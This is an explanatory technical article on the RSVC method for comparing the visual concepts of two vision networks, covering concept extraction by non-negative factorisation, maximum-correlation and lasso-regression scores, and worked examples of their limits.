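# Comparing the concepts of two vision networks: learned linear maps and maximum correlation

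## How a network's activations are turned into concepts that can be compared

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and computes an output, usually a guess at what the image shows. It does this through a series of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. For each image, every neuron produces a number called its activation. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the guesses are mostly right. Nobody chooses what the neurons in the middle layers respond to, and a whole field of research tries to find out after training.

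Two trained networks can be equally accurate, and even produce similar outputs, but have different intermediate activations. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns intermediate activations.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) proposes describing differences between vision networks in terms of things a person can see, such as a bluejay's tail or a background of sky. Its method, RSVC, has two scores, one based on a learned linear map from one network's activations to the other network's concepts, and one based on the highest correlation between single concepts. Both scores use the same extracted concepts, and both have precursors in a comparison of single neurons that Li,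 Yosinski and colleagues published in 2015.

### Why neurons do not line up

The activation matrix, A, records how one layer of a network responds to a set of images, with one row per image and one column per neuron. Running the same images through a second network gives a second matrix whose rows stand for the same images. Neuron 1 in one network need not correspond to neuron 1 in the other, so comparing the matrices column by column isn't meaningful in general.

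Matching columns by position does not work in general, because the tables can differ in width. The last layer before the classifier has 512 channels in a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in a ResNet-50 (both are standard convolutional networks), so most of the larger network's columns would have no match. Even when the widths are the same, the order of the columns is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, does not change the function the network computes. Klabunde and colleagues note that most similarity measures ignore the order of the neurons for this reason.

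Reordering the columns is sometimes enough to match the neurons of two networks, but a feature that sits in one neuron of the first network may be spread over fifty neurons of the second. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes how one can mix all the neurons of a layer with an invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the weights of the next layer, and leave the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues do not think such mixing is harmless, since training is sensitive to it, but it means we can't expect every neuron to have a match in the other network. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 models and did not use individual neurons because they "lack a canonical correspondence across models".

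The usual way around the problem is to report a single number. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the best-known measure of this kind, calculates how similar each pair of images is according to each network, then scores how well the two sets of similarities agree on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't require matching individual neurons between the networks. However, as *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) points out, the score doesn't show which features the two networks share.

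*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the raw CKA score of two unrelated representations is not zero. The score grows roughly with the ratio of neurons to images, so wide networks appear similar partly because of their width.

### Correlation and linear prediction

RSVC uses two pieces of elementary statistics. The first is the Pearson correlation, which measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. To compute it, we subtract each list's mean, multiply the paired remainders, average the products, and divide by both standard deviations. The result lies between -1 and 1. The lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, 12, 14, 16 share no numbers but have a correlation of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on the unit or the starting point. Reversing the second list makes the correlation -1. A value near 0 means that a straight line through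 the data barely helps predict one list from the other.

Linear prediction estimates one number from many neurons' activations by multiplying each activation by a weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant. For example, the prediction for how strongly a picture shows a bird's tail might be 0.8 times the activation of neuron 12, plus 0.3 times the activation of neuron 340, minus 0.5. Fitting means finding the weights that minimize the average squared error on a set of examples.

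One then has to test the weights on examples that were not used to fit them. With as many weights as examples, a linear map can usually reproduce any list of numbers exactly, including noise, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights will work on other examples. In Brain-Score, a neuroscience benchmark on which RSVC draws, researchers fit a linear map from a network's activations to recordings from an animal's brain, then correlate predicted with recorded responses on images not used in the fitting.

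### From images to concepts

Before RSVC, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) designed the extraction procedure in *CRAFT* to explain one network at a time. Kondapaneni and colleagues run it separately on each of the two networks, one class of object at a time.

For each class, Kondapaneni and colleagues first sample 100 images that the network itself assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly. They use the network's predictions instead of the correct labels because the aim is to understand the network, and a set containing only its successes would hide its biases. In an example from the CRAFT paper, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The method traced the mistake to two concepts, dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling. Selecting images by label would have excluded that photograph from the shovel set.

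Kondapaneni and colleagues then resize each image to 224 by 224 pixels and take 16 evenly spaced patches of 64 by 64 pixels. If the patches form a four-by-four grid, neighbours overlap by about 11 pixels, because four patches side by side need 256 pixels. A whole photograph of a bluejay contains a bird, a branch and some sky, while a patch is more likely to contain just one of these. With 100 images this makes 1,600 patches, and from here on each row of A stands for a patch.

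The patches must be enlarged to the network's input size, which could produce strange results. The defence is that the networks' training included random crops of images, so enlarged patches resemble inputs they were trained on. An earlier method cut images along the outlines of objects and filled the rest with a constant value. Fel and colleagues preferred plain crops because the filling can introduce artefacts.

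The way activations are read depends on the type of network. A ResNet produces a small map for each channel, with a value for each position in the patch. Kondapaneni and colleagues average each map over its positions, which leaves one number per channel and discards where in the patch the feature was. A vision transformer splits its input into a sequence of pieces, called tokens, and adds an extra one, the class token, that gathers information for the final decision. For transformers, they keep only the class token. Both methods turn each patch into a single row of numbers.

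The last step is to break A into concepts:

A ≈ UW

Each of the 10 rows of W is a concept, which is a direction in the layer's activation space with one entry per neuron. U has one row per patch and 10 columns, and its entries, the concept coefficients, give the strength of each concept in each patch. Suppose a layer had only three neurons, with a tail concept (4, 0, 1) and a sky concept (0, 3, 1). A patch with coefficients 2 and 1 would have the activations (8, 3, 3), which is twice the tail concept plus the sky concept. The algorithm searches for the U and W whose product is closest to A, without using labels such as "tail" or "sky". A person then works out what a concept is about by looking at the patches with the largest coefficients for it.

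For ResNets, the algorithm is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in U or W. Lee and Seung (1999) argued in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* that NMF learns the parts of objects. Because nothing can be subtracted, a whole has to be a sum of its parts, and parts are easier to recognise than combinations such as "bird minus branch". NMF suits ResNets because their layers end in a function that replaces negative values with zero.

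Vision transformers have no such function at the point where RSVC extracts activations, so the activations can be negative and cannot be the product of two non-negative matrices. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore use semi-non-negative factorisation for these networks, which keeps U non-negative but allows W to have negative entries. A patch still contains a concept to some degree or not at all, but two concept vectors can now cancel on the same neuron. Interpreting concepts as parts that add up to the activation is therefore less exact for transformers than for ResNets.

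### Other dictionaries, and how many concepts to ask for

NMF is one member of a family. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the common methods of finding concepts all approximate A by coefficients times a small set of concept vectors, and differ in the constraints they add. This is dictionary learning, and W is the dictionary. They tested three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images for each class. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

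| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of coefficients at zero | Instability across subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | one concept per patch | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis | concept vectors at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | no negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

NMF is only slightly less accurate than principal component analysis, and its concepts change much less when extracted again from different images. This stability matters for comparing networks because we can learn little from a mismatch between two networks if the concepts of one shift whenever the images change.

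Of this family of methods, most researchers now use the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild the activations. An encoder turns an activation vector into a list of non-negative numbers, and a decoder multiplies each number by its own direction and adds up the results (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*). Training keeps most of the numbers at zero for any given input, and researchers read the few active ones as concepts. RSVC does not depend on the choice of extraction method, and Kondapaneni and colleagues expect better methods to improve it.

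The comparison depends on the number of concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 on the first 200 ImageNet classes. A larger dictionary reconstructs the activations better, but it also produces disproportionately many concepts that the other network seems to lack. The researchers chose 10 to balance reconstruction error against the amount of computation.

Part of the reason the extra concepts are the dissimilar ones may be that dictionary learning tends to split broad concepts into narrower ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a case from language models in which a small autoencoder had one concept for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while larger autoencoders had separate concepts for digits in base64, letters in base64 and so on. The paper attributes such splitting to the method itself, which keeps refining its categories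 as long as the dictionary has room. So the number of concepts "unique" to a network depends partly on the dictionary's size, which the researcher picks.

The dictionary also leaves out part of each network's activations. The reported reconstruction errors for the last layer range from 176.2 for a ResNet-18 to 1,650.8 for a large vision transformer, ViT-L. These errors are not relative, so some of the gap may be due to larger activations. Still, Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that uneven reconstruction may explain some of the patterns in their similarity scores.

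### A shared set of images

Each network now has its own dictionary and coefficients, but the coefficients can't be compared yet. Each network's U describes patches from the images that network put in the class, and the two selections differ. Two columns can be correlated only if each row refers to the same patch in both.

Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore pool the two sets of images and run the whole pool through both networks. The union is better than the overlap, which would exclude the images on which the networks disagree. They keep each dictionary W fixed and compute new coefficients U for every patch in the pool, choosing the U that brings UW closest to the new activations.

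The solver allows only non-negative coefficients. Ordinary least squares could return a coefficient of -0.4 for "tail", which has no meaning in a dictionary whose concepts can only be present or absent. Negative values would also make the new coefficients a different kind of quantity from the old ones. In the geometric terms of *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the non-negative combinations of the concept vectors form a cone, and the solver finds the point of the cone nearest to each patch. Some patches may lie far from the cone, and the coefficients will then describe them poorly. This can happen when an image that only the second network assigned to the class contains things for which the first network's dictionary has no vector.

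### Shared and unique concepts

A user wants a list of the visual concepts that both networks have and those that only one has. Kondapaneni and colleagues introduce RSVC with an example in which both networks represent the sky behind a bluejay, but the second represents the bird's tail poorly. That information could help someone choose between the two networks for a bird survey more than a CKA of 0.7 would.

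Separate dictionaries do not produce such a list by themselves, and pictures of the concepts can mislead. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), a follow-up by the same three authors, demonstrates this with a small network trained on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. It compares an early version of the network, which was 94% accurate, with the final version, which was 98% accurate. NMF with three concepts gave practically the same grid of pictures for both. The two versions differed in small coefficients on digits that the weaker one was unsure about, and a grid of the highest-scoring images never includes those digits. The experiment is tiny and was meant to motivate a rival method, but the mechanism is not specific to digits.

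An alternative is to learn the concepts of several networks together. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this to find concepts that recur across models, and *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a private dictionary for each network, for whatever the shared one does not cover. A drawback of joint training is that adding a network can mean training again. RSVC keeps a separate dictionary for each network and uses scores to determine which concepts are shared.

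## How the two scores are computed

Each network now has a table of concept coefficients for the same patches, U1 for network 1 and U2 for network 2. The correlation score compares the columns of U1 with the columns of U2. The regression score compares one of these tables with the other network's raw activations. Most of the differences between the two scores come from this choice of inputs.

### Pairing each concept with its closest match

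Suppose the class is bluejay. Kondapaneni and colleagues correlate every column of U1 with every column of U2, which gives a 10-by-10 table, R:

R(i, j) = correlation between column i of U1 and column j of U2

If two concepts encode the same thing, they should be strong on the same patches and weak on the same patches, so their entry in R should be close to 1. The concepts come in no particular order, so nothing indicates in advance which column of U2 belongs with which column of U1. The solution is to take the best match. The maximum concept similarity (MCS) of a concept is the largest correlation it has with any concept of the other network:

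MCS of concept i in network 1 = largest R(i, j) over all j

MCS of concept j in network 2 = largest R(i, j) over all i

The mean maximum concept similarity (MMCS) averages these values over concepts and classes for each network, and then averages the two networks:

MMCS = ½ × (mean MCS of network 1's concepts + mean MCS of network 2's concepts)

With 10 concepts in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, MMCS reduces 20,000 maxima to one number for a pair of layers. Kondapaneni and colleagues also tried the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, but did not report it because it gave very similar results.

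Here is an invented table with three concepts per network:

| | Network 2, concept A | Network 2, concept B | Network 2, concept C | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, tail | 0.35 | 0.10 | -0.10 | 0.35 |
| Network 1, sky | -0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Network 1, branch | 0.20 | 0.50 | -0.60 | 0.50 |
| MCS | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 | |

Network 1's concepts have an average MCS of 0.55, and network 2's have an average of 0.42, so the MMCS is 0.48. The two averages differ because concept C has no good match in network 1, while every concept in network 1 has at least a mediocre match in network 2. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used the same maximum to compare two language models and reported each direction of the comparison separately. MMCS combines the two directions into one number, so a network whose concepts are a subset of the other's can get the same score as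 a network whose concepts all differ slightly from the other's.

Sky and branch both have concept B as their best match, which the formula allows. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) prevents such overlaps when comparing two sparse autoencoders by using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In the invented table, that pairing matches tail to A, sky to C and branch to B, with an average of only 0.32. A less strict option is to keep only the pairs in which each member is the other's best match. For two sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model from different random starting points, *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a best-match correlation of 0.770, which rises to 0.871 for mutual best matches.

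The maximum is also signed, so the formula uses the correlation of 0.50 between branch and B, not the stronger correlation of -0.60 between branch and C. If the formula ignored signs, the MMCS in this example would be 0.58 instead of 0.48. One reason to keep the signs is that coefficients cannot be negative, so a correlation of -0.60 means that C tends to be present where the branch is absent. C might be a concept for plain background, which few people would call the same concept as a branch. But C does carry information about branches, which the correlation score leaves out. The choice may not matter much in practice. When *SharedSAE* matched the individual coordinates of language models' activations, the median was 0.14 with signs ignored and 0.13 with signs kept.

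Because MCS is the maximum of several correlations, chance alone usually makes it positive, even if the two sets of concepts are unrelated. Kondapaneni and colleagues compute the correlations on 50 images per class, or 800 patches. If the patches were independent, the highest correlation among 10 unrelated candidates would average about 0.05. But the 16 patches from one photograph tend to be similar. If we treat only the 50 images as independent, the average is about 0.22. An MCS of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are related.

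Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs of concepts from their language models. Pairs with a correlation near 1 were mostly very simple concepts that responded to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex concepts mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because both members of a pair responded to the same theme but with different strengths on different examples. If vision concepts behave the same way, a person might give the same label to both concepts in a pair with an MCS of 0.6.

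### A different measure with the same initials

Papers on sparse autoencoders also use the abbreviation MMCS, but there it stands for mean max cosine similarity. The measure appeared in 2022 in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from the AI safety company Conjecture. The researchers generated artificial activations from a known set of directions and trained an autoencoder on them. To check whether it had recovered the directions, they found each true direction's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction and averaged these values. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

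The cosine version is still in use. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which tests interpretability methods on a language model whose true vectors are known, gives the formula as

mean max cosine similarity = (1/N) × sum over true vectors u of the largest cos(u, r) over learned vectors r

This looks like one half of RSVC's MMCS, with a cosine in place of a correlation. More importantly, it compares concept vectors, the rows of W, whereas RSVC compares coefficients, the columns of U.

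Concept vectors from two networks usually can't be compared by cosine. Layers often differ in width, and the cosine is undefined for vectors with different numbers of dimensions. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) matches concepts by cosine but could not do so even between parts of a single language model, because they had 2,048 and 2,304 dimensions. The two language models that Wang and colleagues compared both have 768 dimensions, so a cosine could be calculated, but it would not be meaningful because their dimensions do not correspond. A meaningful cosine needs a shared activation space, such as that of two autoencoders trained on the same layer.

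Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two measures can disagree completely, even if both autoencoders rebuild the activations perfectly. Two concepts can point in the same direction (a cosine of 1) but be active on different inputs (an activation similarity of 0), or they can always be active together (an activation similarity of 1) but point in directions at right angles (a cosine of 0). A published "MMCS" of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it is. The cosine version has the practical advantage of needing no data once the dictionaries are trained, because the vectors are part of the dictionary.

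### Predicting a concept from the whole layer

The regression score starts with one concept of network 1, say the bluejay's tail, and its column of coefficients in U1. Kondapaneni and colleagues then fit a linear map that predicts this column from A2, the activation matrix of network 2:

predicted column of U1 = A2 × weights

The inputs are all of network 2's activations in the layer, not the 10 concepts extracted from them. The map can therefore still recover the tail from the neurons if network 2's dictionary has no tail concept or has blended the tail with something else. It can't use information that was lost before A2 was computed, such as where in the patch a ResNet's channel was active.

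In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues also used a sparse linear map between two layers, but they predicted the other network's neurons and measured similarity by the prediction error. RSVC replaces the neurons with concepts because separate explanations for 2,048 neurons would be too many for anyone to read.

Because there can be far more neurons than patches, Kondapaneni and colleagues use the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

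(1/n) × sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of absolute weights

where n is the number of patches and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each unit of weight has a cost, so a neuron that barely improves the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero. The result is a short list of neurons. Kondapaneni and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 after trying several values on part of the data. A stronger penalty lowers the scores.

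An example in the documentation of celer, the software they used for the fit, shows what the penalty does. Two identical inputs take the values 0, 1 and 2, and so does the target. Without a penalty, many pairs of weights would fit perfectly, including 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. With a penalty of 0.1, the software returns weights of 0.85 and 0, plus a constant of 0.15. The duplicate input drops out and the other weight shrinks, so the predictions are 0.15, 1 and 1.85. Two of these differ from the target values, but the correlation with the target is still 1. The same map would look imperfect if measured by prediction error, as in the 2015 comparison.

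Shrinkage is harmless in this example because only one input matters. If a concept depends on several neurons, the penalty can shrink some weights more than others and remove weak contributors. The correlation then falls as well.

Before fitting, Kondapaneni and colleagues standardise the inputs and targets, shifting and scaling each column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Without this step, the penalty would depend on arbitrary units. A neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect as an equally informative neuron with large activations, so the penalty on its weight would be larger. The scale of concept coefficients is also arbitrary, since doubling a concept vector and halving its coefficients leaves their product unchanged.

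The meaning of "0.1" is slightly unclear because the formula in the RSVC paper divides the squared errors by n, while celer divides them by 2n. With a single standardised neuron, the paper's formula sets the weight to zero if the neuron's correlation with the concept is below 0.05, and celer does so if it is below 0.10. If Kondapaneni and colleagues passed 0.1 to celer unchanged, the penalty was twice as strong as the published formula implies. This hardly matters for comparisons within their paper, where all pairs of networks had the same penalty, but someone who repeats the calculation with other software could get higher scores just because of the different scaling.

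The rest of the procedure guards against overfitting. For every concept, Kondapaneni and colleagues fit the lasso five times, on different folds of equal size, and average the weights. For a linear map this is about the same as averaging the five predictions. A neuron selected in only one fit keeps a fifth of its weight, which reduces the effect of chance selections. They then apply the averaged map to images from the dataset's validation or test split, which neither the regression nor the vision networks were trained on. Finally, they convert the predictions back to the original units and correlate them with the true coefficients.

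The resulting correlation is the cross-model concept similarity (CMCS). Each concept has its own CMCS, between -1 and 1. The score depends on direction, because predicting network 1's concepts from network 2 is a different task from the reverse.

The weights can be negative, so the sign restriction in MCS does not apply. Suppose network 2 had a neuron that behaved like concept C in the invented table, and its correlation with network 1's branch was -0.60. A negative weight on that neuron would produce a prediction whose correlation with the branch was +0.60.

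Kondapaneni and colleagues also predict each network's concepts from its own activations, and call the result same-model concept similarity (SMCS). It gives a practical estimate of how high CMCS would be if the two networks were as similar as possible. If a concept has a CMCS of 0.7 and an SMCS of 0.95, most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the difference between the networks. If its SMCS is also 0.7, the concept is hard to predict with a sparse linear map even in the network it came from, so the low CMCS is not evidence that the other network lacks it.

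A network's activations don't perfectly predict its own concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute this to reconstruction error, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the solver allowed negative coefficients, ordinary least squares would make U an exact linear function of A, however large the error. Instead, the solver sets coefficients that would be negative to zero, which creates a kink that a linear map can't reproduce. Reconstruction error matters because it leaves some patches outside the cone of non-negative combinations, where the kink arises. The lasso penalty and the limited number of patches may lower SMCS further.

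### Ears and snouts on eight patches

Kondapaneni and colleagues illustrate a weakness of the correlation score with pictures of dogs. One network's dictionary has a single concept for ears and snouts, and the other's has a separate concept for each. In a small example with eight patches, patches 1 and 2 show ears, patches 3 and 4 show snouts, and the other four show neither.

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
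|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, ears or snouts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2, ears | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2, snouts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To correlate the merged concept with ears, we first subtract their means, which are 0.5 and 0.25. We then multiply the two differences on each patch, which gives 0.375 on each of the first two patches, -0.125 on each of the next two, and 0.125 on each of the last four. These products average 0.125. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.433, so the correlation is 0.125 / (0.5 × 0.433), or about 0.58. The calculation for snouts gives the same result.

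So each of the three concepts has an MCS of 0.58, and the MMCS is also 0.58. Yet the coefficients for ears and snouts add up to the coefficient for the merged concept on every patch. If network 2 has a neuron for ears and a neuron for snouts, a linear map with equal weights on the two predicts the merged concept with a correlation of 1. The lasso penalty doesn't lower this correlation, because it shrinks both weights by the same amount.

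The value 0.58 is particular to this example. Suppose a concept is present at full strength in a share p of the patches, and the other dictionary splits it into m equal parts that never overlap. Then its correlation with each part is

√((1 − p) / (m − p))

With p = 0.5 and m = 2, we get 0.58 again. A concept present in only a tenth of the patches would have a correlation of 0.69 with each half. Splitting the p = 0.5 concept into four parts instead of two lowers the correlation to 0.38. So the correlation score falls as one dictionary becomes finer than the other, even if both networks represent the same things. Suvorikova and colleagues do not subtract the means, so their measure gives 1/√m for such a split, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.5 for four, regardless of how common the concept is.

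We can see more clearly what the regression adds when we predict in the other direction, from network 1 to network 2's ears. The result depends on which of two cases holds for network 1's neurons.

In the first case, network 1 has one neuron for ears and another for snouts. Its activations are (1, 0) on patches 1 and 2, (0, 1) on patches 3 and 4, and (0, 0) on the rest. But its dictionary can hold only one concept, and the factorisation produces the vector (0.5, 0.5). The best coefficient for each of the first four patches is then 1, which gives the merged concept in the table. The reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5) for both ears and snouts, so the difference between them is left in the reconstruction error.

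In the second case, both neurons respond equally to ears and snouts. The activations are (1, 1) on the first four patches and (0, 0) on the rest, and the concept vector is (1, 1). The coefficients are again 1 on the first four patches and 0 on the others, and this time the reconstruction is perfect.

| | Network 1's neurons separate ears from snouts | Network 1's neurons do not separate them |
|---|---|---|
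| Correlation of the merged concept with ears | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Merged concept predicted from network 2's neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Ears predicted from network 1's neurons | 1 | 0.58 |

When the neurons separate the two, the map puts all its weight on the ear neuron and predicts ears perfectly. If the neurons don't separate them, any linear map must predict the same value for all of patches 1 to 4, so the correlation is at most 0.58.

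The correlation score is the same in both cases because it uses U1 and U2, which are identical in both. But the networks differ in what they represent only in the second case; in the first, the two factorisations just happened to divide up the same information differently. This is part of why Kondapaneni and colleagues call the correlation score a noisy lower bound on similarity.

In the middle row of the table, the merged concept gets a perfect regression score from network 2, although nothing in network 2 combines ears and snouts; the map combines them. A high CMCS therefore shows only that the map can assemble a concept from the other network's activations, not that the other network has the concept.

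### Data and computing time

The correlation score uses 50 training images per class, which gives 800 patches. The regression uses 5 to 200 training images per class, or 80 to 3,200 patches. With only five images, the lasso has to choose among 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons using 80 patches, so scores for such classes are presumably much less reliable than scores for classes with 200 images. By default, the correlation score uses images on which the networks were trained, while the regression score is evaluated on held-out images. A direct comparison of their values has to correct for this difference.

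Kondapaneni and colleagues report running times for a comparison of a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a desktop computer with one RTX 4090 graphics card:

| | Correlation score | Regression score |
|---|---|---|
| Layers compared | all selected layers | last layer only |
| Computing the comparison | 4 hours | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Evaluating the regression | none | 38 minutes |

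The correlation run takes longer in total than the regression run, but far less time per pair of layers. It compares each of 17 layers of the ResNet-18 with each of nearly 50 layers of the ResNet-50, which makes about 800 pairs, at an average of about 18 seconds per pair. The regression run covers a single pair and takes 2.5 hours. At that rate, 800 pairs would take 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. This is an overestimate, because most earlier layers have fewer neurons than the last one, but the regression would still be much slower.

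The regression score takes longer to compute because it requires many lasso fits. Each class has 20 concepts, 10 from each network. The score predicts every concept once from each network, with five fits per prediction, which adds up to 200 fits per class for a single pair of layers. The correlation score needs one table of 100 correlations. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore use the correlation score for a rough map of which layers resemble which, and the regression score for a closer look at one pair of layers. More than half of the comparison's total time of 19 hours and 36 minutes went into a separate calculation of how much each concept contributes to a network's decisions.

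## What theory says each score can detect

Kondapaneni and colleagues argue that the correlation score is a lower bound on similarity. If so, a high score shows that two concepts are similar, but a low score doesn't show that the other layer lacks the concept.

The claim has a short proof for an idealised version of the method. RSVC differs from that version in several ways, each of which can raise the "lower bound" above the score it is meant to bound.

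### Why the correlation score should be the lower one

For any concept of network 1, such as the bluejay's tail, least squares finds the linear combination of network 2's neurons that correlates most strongly with the concept's column of coefficients, t. If we scale and shift a list of predictions p to fit t as closely as possible, the remaining mean squared error is 1 − r² times the variance of t, where r is the correlation between p and t. A smaller error therefore means a higher squared correlation, and least squares finds the smallest error that any linear combination of those neurons can reach.

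Now suppose that every column of U2 is itself a linear combination of network 2's neurons. Each column is then one of the combinations that least squares had to beat or equal, so:

MCS of a concept ≤ correlation of its best linear prediction from the other network's neurons

The inequality holds for every concept and therefore for averages, so the MMCS can't exceed the average of the ideal regression scores in the two directions.

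The best linear prediction of t from all ten columns of U2 is a useful intermediate between the two scores. Although RSVC does not calculate it, this quantity separates the causes that Kondapaneni and colleagues give for the gap. Predicting from ten columns instead of one accounts for splitting and merging, as when separate concepts for ears and snouts add up to a merged one. Predicting from the neurons instead of the ten columns recovers what the dictionary left out. This could be a lot, because ten concept vectors span at most ten of the 2,048 dimensions in the last layer of a ResNet-50.

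### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that coefficients are linear in the activations. In RSVC, the coefficients are only piecewise linear, because the non-negative solver creates a kink wherever a coefficient reaches zero.

This can break the bound. For example, suppose network 2 has two neurons with activations x and y, and a dictionary with the concept vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). When x is greater than y, a patch's activations equal x − y times the first vector plus y times the second. When y is greater than x, the first coefficient would have to be negative, so the solver sets it to zero.

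| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron x | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Coefficient of the vector (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a concept in network 1 has the coefficients 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, its MCS is 1, but the best linear prediction of these coefficients from x and y has a correlation of only 0.89.

We can work out how bad this can get. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists after subtracting their means, and the angle between two lists is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third. Let r be the correlation between network 1's concept and its match in network 2. Let s be the correlation with which network 2's own neurons linearly predict that match. Then:

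correlation of the best linear prediction ≥ rs − √(1 − r²) × √(1 − s²)

If s is 1, the right-hand side is r, which is the original bound. In the example, r is 1 and s is 0.89, so the guarantee is 0.89, and the prediction reaches exactly that. With r = 0.8 and s = 0.95, the guarantee drops to 0.57, but this is the worst case. If the two mismatches are unrelated, the best prediction reaches at least rs, which is 0.76.

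The quantity s is the same-model score (SMCS) without the penalty. Kondapaneni and colleagues use SMCS as a ceiling for the regression score, and it is equally useful for judging whether the correlation score works as a floor.

The lasso penalty causes a separate problem, because it worsens the learned map's predictions more when a concept needs more neurons. If a concept is the equal sum of q uncorrelated, standardised neurons, its correlation with each of them is 1/√q. With the published formula's threshold of 0.05, a concept spread over more than 400 such neurons would get only zero weights, and the prediction would be a constant. With celer's threshold of 0.10, this happens with 100 neurons. An unpenalised map would predict the same concept perfectly, and a dictionary that happened to contain it would give an MCS of 1. This example is extreme, because real neurons are correlated and few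 concepts can be spread this evenly.

Limited data also makes the bound less likely to hold, because it lowers the regression score and raises the correlation score. The regression weights partly fit noise in the patches used to fit them, which lowers the score on new images. The correlation score has no weights to fit, but taking a maximum favours correlations that are high by chance.

Kondapaneni and colleagues checked the claim on the last layers of four pairs of networks, computing both scores on images the networks had trained on. Most, but not all, concepts had a higher regression score than maximum correlation score. The bound is therefore only a tendency, and we should not use it to rule anything out for a single concept.

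### What splitting costs

Splitting a concept into equal parts lowers its similarity to its best match, as the example of ears and snouts showed. Suvorikova and colleagues also cover unequal parts, with their measure that does not subtract the means:

similarity of h and k = mean of (h × k) / √(mean of h² × mean of k²)

They call the mean of h² the energy of a concept. Suppose one dictionary has a concept with strengths h, and the other replaces it with several parts. Each part equals h on its own set of patches and is zero elsewhere. Wherever part i is active, h × k and k² are the same number, so the mean of h × k is simply the part's energy, mᵢ. If m is the energy of the whole concept, then:

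similarity of the whole and part i = mᵢ / √(m × mᵢ) = √(mᵢ/m)

A part's similarity to the whole concept depends on its share of the energy (the sum of squared strengths), not its share of the patches. Suppose a concept has strength 2 on 20 patches and strength 1 on 80 others. The strong patches contribute 20 × 4 = 80 to the sum of squares, and the weak ones contribute 80 × 1 = 80. If the other dictionary splits the concept into these two parts, each part has a similarity of 0.71 to the whole, although one covers four times as many patches as the other.

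When a concept splits unevenly, with one part taking 90% of the energy, the whole concept and the large part each have a similarity of 0.95 to their best match, but the small part has only 0.32. Someone reading the scores would see a nearly perfect match and a concept that looks unique to one network.

The formula carries over to correlation only approximately, because correlation subtracts the means. If a concept is present at full strength in a share p of the patches, and one part holds a fraction f of it, then:

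correlation of the whole and the part = √f × √((1 − p) / (1 − fp))

The first factor is the result of Suvorikova and colleagues. The second is a correction that is never above 1, and it matters more the more common the concept is:

| Share of patches with the concept | Correlation with a half | Correlation with a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 |
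| 90% | 0.30 | 0.18 |

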